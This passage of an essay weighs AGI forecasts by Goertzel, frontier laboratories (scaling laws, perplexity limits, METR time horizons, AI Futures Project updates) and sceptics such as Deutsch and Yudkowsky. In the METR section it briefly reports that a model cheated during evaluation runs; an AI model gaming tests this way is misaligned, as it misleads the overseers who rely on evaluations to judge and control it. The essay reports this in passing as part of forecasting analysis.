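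The listener usually wants to know how likely AGI is with or without the funding, and that requires two more numbers. If the builder has a 20% chance of getting the money, and a 5% chance of success without it, the overall chance of AGI is:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

So a forecast that sounds like 70% is really 18% once the chance of funding is included. Builders who have spent years looking for money are well placed to estimate that chance, so they have no reason to leave it out. It also helps to ask them in advance for two forecasts, one with the funding and one without, so that one can be scored whether or not the money arrives.

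When a condition is not met, there may also be indirect evidence about what would have happened if it had been. Goertzel had the money once, when his first AI company, Webmind, was well funded for a short time around the end of the 1990s. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, attribute Webmind's failure to produce practical AGI to the computing infrastructure of the time. This suggests that money was not the only thing he needed, but the evidence is weak because the funding was brief and the hardware dates from decades ago.

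The later history of the software is stronger evidence. Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, is a new system based on the same theories of mind. Goertzel and colleagues say they redesigned the software from the ground up to make it more scalable, easier to use and mathematically more elegant, with new ideas in its mathematics, architecture and algorithms. More money might have brought the redesign forward by years. But a fully funded team following the original plan would probably still have found that the software needed a redesign, and the estimate of three to ten years seems not to have allowed time for that.

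### Language models, Hyperon and the forecasts since 2024

Goertzel's recent forecasts are closer and mostly lack a funding condition. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* reports his statement at a 2024 summit that AGI could arrive as early as 2027, instead of 2029 or 2030. In January 2026, Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, called AGI that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. Later in the year, Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, wrote that it could come in as little as 12 to 18 months, but could easily take 36 to 48. He told Shapira that 2029 was still a good estimate, with 2027 and 2032 as possible alternatives. (He has also named an exact day. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a list of experts' guesses, some of them jokes, in which he chose 8 December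 2026, his 60th birthday.)

These forecasts are about the whole field rather than Goertzel's own systems. Although he has worked on his own designs for more than thirty years, he takes his central date, 2029, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated it from the growth of computing power in a 2005 book. Goertzel praises Kurzweil for plotting the data and believing it. He still expects his own team to reach human-level intelligence before the large companies do.

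By Goertzel's own account, the condition he set in the 2000s has now been met, because humanity began trying in earnest around the time of ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so ten years of really trying would end in late 2032. His forecast can be scored then, but only as a forecast about the field.

Goertzel's view of large language models lies between the expectation that scaling them will produce AGI and the belief that they are a dead end. He told Shapira that a language model could be a valuable component, a kind of "knowledge oracle" that the main reasoning process queries, but he doesn't think it can be the centre of the system. He thinks the models are poor at connecting their reasoning to observed reality, at several kinds of memory, and at creativity. They also stop learning when training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. Developers freeze a model partly because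 of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new material. Goertzel thinks the AI literature already contains the ideas needed to fix these problems and that the remaining job is to integrate them.

Events in 2026 weaken this view somewhat. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to the test of unannounced tasks that he considered promising in 2011, and a model from the language-model tradition did well on it. His complaint that the models only recombine what developers feed into them is also harder to defend after OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. In January, Goertzel had correctly predicted that AI might make progress on the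 Clay Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

He could reply, as he told Shapira, that the successful systems in mathematics and programming are already hybrids, in which other software checks the language model's work. That is true of many of them. But on that view, if a language model with enough tools attached reaches human level, both Goertzel and the companies that built it will be able to say they were right. To avoid that, he would have to say in advance how much of the work the other parts must do.

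The NESS (2024), a sceptics' website, considered Goertzel's general approach of connecting many narrow systems a viable way to build an AGI, and compared it with the way brains work, but said it was a huge leap to expect AGI from it within a few years. Goertzel would presumably answer that connecting narrow systems is not enough, since his components also have to help one another when they get stuck. That requirement makes his design more interesting but also harder to finish.

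Hyperon is still incomplete. Goertzel lists the parts his teams now have, including a shared knowledge store called the Atomspace, a programming language called MeTTa, the PLN logic and the ECAN attention mechanism from the older design, and a newer framework for neural networks that keep learning. He says the infrastructure exists "in early but scalable form", but the full human-level architecture still has to be built on top of it. He also repeats his 2011 point that the big payoff comes only when all the parts work together.

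OmegaClaw, one of the newer parts, could make a partial test possible. It is an agent that combines a language model with components of Hyperon, which, according to Goertzel, give it effective long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. A team could run it on the same long tasks with and without those components. If they help as much as he expects, the difference should be large enough to measure now, before the rest of Hyperon is finished.

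## Frontier laboratories: measured trends can stand in for a theory of intelligence

Wang and Goertzel each started from a theory of intelligence and designed a system to fit it. The frontier laboratories mostly work without such a theory. They train a very large network to predict text, measure how it improves with more data and computing power, and use the measurements to plan the next one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay he published as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a much simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

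If measured trends can stand in for a theory of intelligence, a builder may be able to forecast intelligence without knowing what it is. Similarly, a harbour master who doesn't know that the moon causes tides can predict next week's high tides from a long record of past ones, as long as nothing changes the harbour.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. Like Wang's "no major remaining conceptual problem", this is about whether the ideas suffice. OpenAI set dates separately, including one for an AI research intern. Wang based his claim on a definition of intelligence and a logic derived from it, without measurements of a finished system. Altman had years of measurements of systems that people already used, but no theory implying that more of the same leads to AGI.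 Wang would be wrong if his theory lacked a necessary mechanism, and Altman would be wrong if the improvement stopped too soon. Both statements leave unclear what counts as success, since "traditionally understood" is hardly more exact than Wang's "to me".

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The model in the 25% example has a perplexity of 4, which matches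 the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, published one of the best-known versions of the formula in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
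- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens of data (D), the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, it is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so lowering the loss by 0.12 takes about a hundred times as much computing power.

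Increasing a model's scale improves its performance by a small but dependable amount. *Scaling Laws*, a textbook chapter, describes the relation as remarkably smooth and close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory will therefore commit a year of computing time based on a curve fitted to small models.

OpenAI tested such a curve on GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes fitting a similar formula to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after training began, the team predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely without looking at partial results. Neither Wang nor Goertzel ever predicted a number for an unfinished system that the finished system then matched. OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but it reported that some abilities remained hard to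 predict.

### From prediction error to ability

Predicting a model's loss helps forecast AGI only if the loss indicates what the model will be able to do. Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's own loss figures, under the name log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models went below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for the model that did the mathematics. Nobody in 2023 could have worked out from that increase that a machine would solve famous open problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would arrive at which log-perplexity. Pachocki expects further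 transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but concedes that he does not know what they will be.

Ability can also rise a great deal while the loss stays where it is. Laboratories measure the loss on the raw model, after it has learned to predict text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

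| Model | Loss of the raw model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who had only the loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, but o3 was well ahead of it. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

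Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose raw versions predict text equally well, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading laboratories' private models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would not show up in the loss.

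Some forecasters have therefore tried to predict test scores more directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods on past data. The simpler ones predict a score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score on a particular test. All of them extend a pattern among existing models, which, like the loss curve, may not hold if training methods change.

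### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026 because he wanted laboratories to adopt perplexity as a shared measure. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal is about safety, but it bears on forecasting because such limits work only if the measurements track what the models can do.

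Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A laboratory can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a cap on the loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

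Laboratories are also hard to compare because each measures its loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/8. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

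Pachocki had anticipated much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that his essay lists progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the problems. They add that a developer could game the measure with a capable model that never used the letter Z, since it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. They still favour the proposal as one limit among several. Pachocki and Kaplan agree that the loss is a good measure of pretraining. For a forecast of AGI, Kaplan's first objection is the most damaging, because a builder cannot use the loss to predict human-level ability without also forecasting what reinforcement learning will add.

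The loss curve has also bent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next window, would take more than three years at the old rate but takes less than six months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the bend is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. Either way, someone extending the line in 2025 would have had no warning of the change.

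### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to relate to work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers collected more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the average time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) as the length of each task. They then run each AI model six times on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

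p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 12 hours and b = 1 has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

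METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

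The newest models are also harder to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model had cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of METR's time horizon plot in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

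Outside analysts have checked the method, and its estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. However, the irregularity lies between about 2 and 30 minutes,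 and for longer tasks equal multiples are close to equal steps, as far as the data go.

Choosing the doubling time is harder. When Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast in January 2026, the data supported two different rates, and she had to decide how much weight to give each. The long-run rate implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up. By March she thought that guess was much too conservative.

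### From a work month to a work year

Suppose a forecaster defines human level as doing a month of skilled work, 167 hours, with 80% reliability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026. The number of doublings still needed is:

log₂(167 / 3) = 5.8

At four months each, they take about 23 months, which gives early 2028. At seven months each, they take about 41 months, which gives autumn 2029.

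Another forecaster might choose a work year of 2,000 hours, because new employees often need more than a month to become useful. That takes log₂(2,000 / 3) = 9.4 doublings.

| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings from 3 hours | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 5.8 | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | mid-2029 | autumn 2031 |

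The four dates span about three and a half years, although they all start from the same measurement. More data should help with the choice between doubling times of four and seven months, but it won't help much with the choice between task lengths of a month and a year. METR measures how long a task models can do, not how long a task an AGI should be able to do. Wang left the standard for "human-level" vague, and it is still missing here, although it would now be expressed in hours.

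The forecasts also depend on what kind of work the hours measure. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since people who know a project well would often be faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from general capability scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a forecaster who trusts the internal figures but assumes the same pace of growth would add 20 months to dates based on the faster trend and about three years to those based on the slower one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October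 than the extrapolations implied, which would push the dates back further.

Naam's ratios are only a rough guide, because they compare an estimate with a measurement on quite different tasks. But other evidence points in the same direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that top its capability index.

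### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the best-known forecast of this kind. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which the leading company has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027. Todd notes that the scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and that their median forecasts were later.

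The group's later model estimates how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it the first Automated Coder will need. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so it doubles if a new training method gets the same result with half the computing power. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To find the amount of effective compute needed, the group at first extended METR's trend until it reached a horizon that they judged long enough. The model also allows for AI speeding up AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster and brings the later milestones closer together.

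By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements and partly because Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the threshold. With the new data, he put the current doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the threshold alone removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

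Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness. Their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It adds two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and extrapolates the growth of the result. For example, programmers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI have a value of 0.5. After three doublings the value is 4, so they work five times as fast. The resulting dates were only slightly earlier, and the broader evidence made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The second method still requires a judgment about how large a speed-up is equivalent to replacing the programmers.

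The next revision was much larger. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

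The cause was a single estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, an AI-driven speed-up of that size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The November forecast therefore depends on an uncertain estimate that outsiders cannot check.

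Over about nineteen months, the group moved its dates later and then most of the way back. The sizes of these shifts are approximate because the milestones differ somewhat. To its credit, the group published each change with the reasons for it. It also changed its views in response to evidence, which Wang had few occasions to do under his ten-year plan. Still, a reader who took any one of these dates as settled would have had to revise it by a year or more within months.

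### What extrapolation cannot check

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue. Laboratories can check some of them, because they know what chips and data they have ordered, but others are temporary by nature. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, expected the growth of horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of laboratories' computing power. A laboratory that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold quite easily, but one that uses half can at most double it, a limit that the plotted trend does not show.

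Speed-ups are just as hard to predict. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at about the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Self-improvement could change the rate again. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses METR's graph as evidence for early AGI, but calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in its model. It gives a 25% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, by 2027 and a 50% chance only by 2034. Much of the gap between those dates comes from doubts about whether the trend will continue or measures the right thing.

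A trend also covers only what somebody has measured. In early 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said on one of its podcasts that he saw no clear trend to extrapolate for agency, meaning the ability to carry out plans and adapt them to changing circumstances. Models had improved enormously at mathematics, but one had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. METR's horizons have since provided a trend for long software tasks. There is still no comparable record for choosing good research questions, and METR's results on judgment suggest that a builder should not assume this skill will improve along the same trend as coding.

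The laboratories' approach has a large advantage over Wang's and Goertzel's because its errors show up quickly. Wang had to wait ten years to learn that his date was wrong, and Goertzel's theory predicts little visible progress before the system is nearly complete. Someone who predicts next year's loss or time horizon can check the prediction next year and correct the rate. But each success confirms the forecast only over the range tested. The longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May 2026 was 16 hours, and a work month is ten times that. If present methods lack an idea that such long work requires, as the sceptics believe, forecasters would not see this in the plot until the line began to flatten.

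## Sceptics: missing ideas cannot be given a date

Most sceptics who think an idea is still missing accept that AGI is possible. They object to putting a year on it, because the forecast would have to include the time until somebody has that idea.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the general form of this argument in 1957, in the preface to a book against theories that claim to predict the course of history. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book, Popper argued that nobody can predict history because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict by scientific methods. His reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a future discovery would already know it, so it would not be a future discovery.

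Popper allowed for some forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that scientific predictions are mostly conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can give an eclipse an unconditional date only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas AI research is not isolated and does not repeat itself.

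His argument most undermines forecasts based on a work plan. Suppose a builder has all but one of the ideas the system needs. The builder can't schedule the remaining work without knowing what the missing idea is, because it might take a week to program, or it might need a new kind of chip and ten years of training data.

But someone can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will contain. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls a seminar in September 2025 at which someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. He bet on AI, and fourteen months later he was right, although he had no idea how the proof would go. He did not name a year, which would have required a rough sense of how many new ideas the problem needed and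 how often such ideas turn up.

### Deutsch's single idea and Goertzel's reply

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, applied Popper's philosophy to AGI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades. He wrote that people are intelligent because they can create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nobody understood this process well enough to program it. He compared treating an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. He expected the breakthrough to come from philosophy.

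Deutsch did not conclude from this that AGI was far away. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information that makes the difference must fit into the small part of our DNA that chimpanzees lack. He therefore found it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Someone could have such an idea next week, or not for a century.

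Goertzel answered him the same year in an essay, *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of integrating many components. If he was right, builders could plan for all of these problems and did not have to wait for a philosophical breakthrough.

The hardware part of Goertzel's reply has held up best. Laboratories have made great progress since 2012 by using far more computing power, without first settling how explanations arise. They used experiences and rewards, much like the methods Deutsch said could not work. Deutsch's essay looks wrong about what such methods can achieve, although he can still argue that the resulting systems lack what he meant by general intelligence.

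Deutsch has accepted a test for AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting on 24 September 2025 at which Sam Altman asked him about a future model that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said he would be convinced if the model could also explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. He puts great weight on the choice because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations.

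No model has passed this test yet. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he worked out with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists still dispute it. Even if the proposal is correct, it may not count as a pass, because Chandrasekaran appears to have chosen the problem.

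### Wright, Fermi and the feeling of distance

A necessary idea can also be closer than the experts think. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives two examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi, about a year after the first remark, put nuclear power fifty years off if it was possible at all, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation.)

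Wright and Fermi were builders, and few people at the time knew more about their problems. But Yudkowsky picked these two cases to make a point, so they don't show how often builders are too pessimistic. Wang and Goertzel were too optimistic. Fermi's 90% confidence that the reaction would fail wasn't much of an error, since it left a 10% chance that the reaction would work.

Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the cases being typical. He grants that people also said "decades" when the right answer was decades, but he denies that they could tell which situation they were in. An engineer who does not see how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. He argues that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to obtain, and that this knowledge will probably come only when the puzzle is complete.

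Yudkowsky does allow insiders some foresight. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was remote, because by then he saw how to build it. Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. A builder in the leading project might be able to predict that far ahead, but Wang was predicting ten years ahead.

### Early dates as well as late ones

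A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, so a person who gives that estimate just before rolling a 1 has made no mistake.

The same model shows how much depends on the number of missing ideas. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have a 1 in 20 chance each year of finding the next idea they need, and that they have to find the ideas one after another. These are the chances that they will have found them all:

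| Ideas still missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

Someone who thinks it equally likely that one or three ideas are missing should average those two rows, which gives about a 21% chance within ten years and a 36% chance within twenty. So this person can't promise AGI in the 2030s or rule it out.

A confident date for AGI, whether early or late, needs evidence about how many ideas are missing or how hard they are to find. Not knowing what is missing doesn't show that a lot is missing, so it doesn't support the common conclusion that AGI is a long way off.

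### The debate in 2025

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen held that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. He argued that evolution found these ideas through an immensely rich search and that people have found few of them so far. He saw no strong evidence that existing AI systems contained the rest, so he thought forecasts should be spread over a long period. Demski put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Benson-Tilsen kept asking what could justify so much confidence and why, even if AI systems had succeeded at more and more tasks, this should continue until they succeeded at truly novel ones.

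The question is fair, but Benson-Tilsen was also confident. He gave the laboratories' current line of work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. Ignorance alone can't justify a number that low, since even with one idea missing, the table gives a 23% chance within five years. He argued that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary depth, that a lucky one has a single such idea in a lifetime, and that the laboratories are not working on them anyway. That may be true, but it means he claims to know roughly how hard the missing pieces are, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could know in advance.

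An attendee of an earlier live session compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski suggested a remedy for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, so the attendee thought he ought to expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail to fix a weakness and try again as often as they like. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because if AI becomes good enough at programming and research, it can help with the rest. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help much, because ten times as much free time doesn't produce ten times as many deep ideas.

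### What the sceptics say is missing

Three abilities come up again and again. One is continual learning, which Goertzel also finds lacking in language models.

Another is data efficiency, since language models are trained on vastly more text than any child hears. In the debate, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a child gets. The models matched GPT-2, a system from 2019, with some changes to the design and repeated passes over the same data. He took this as a sign that the difference comes largely from where laboratories have put their effort. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far weaker than the models trained on the whole internet. The result weakens the claim that such networks can't learn from so little data, but it doesn't show that they can learn as well as a child.

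The third is original ideas. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes coming up with an idea from copying it. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, while language models take the concept from human text. Demski thought models were slightly original and would become more so.

Two of the best-known sceptics about language models are building alternatives. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company to pursue systems that learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms instead of word by word or pixel by pixel. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, and thinks imitating human text is the wrong foundation. In 2022 he and two colleagues published the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme.

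LeCun and Sutton are therefore sceptical of other people's projects while pursuing their own. Each believes he knows roughly where the missing idea lies, so each faces the question Goertzel put to Wang of how he can know that nothing else is missing. Their diagnoses overlap, but they would start in different places. When experts agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is, their lists are better read as hypotheses than as a complete inventory.

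### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2025 both debaters agreed that language models did poorly on truly novel problems. Demski reported that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got a plausible argument with a basic logical error. Newer versions made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot. This weakness looked like a good candidate for a conceptual gap, since years of improvement had not removed it.

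By the end of 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known method guarantees at least about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

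Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the AI's paper bewildering and told him it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", but she also said it introduces a completely new construction. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

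Moshkovitz's judgment is a problem for Benson-Tilsen's position. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, anything that produces a novel idea must have originated it, since there was nobody to copy it from. A completely new construction would therefore be an original idea, and a model from the tradition he doubted produced it just over a year after the debate.

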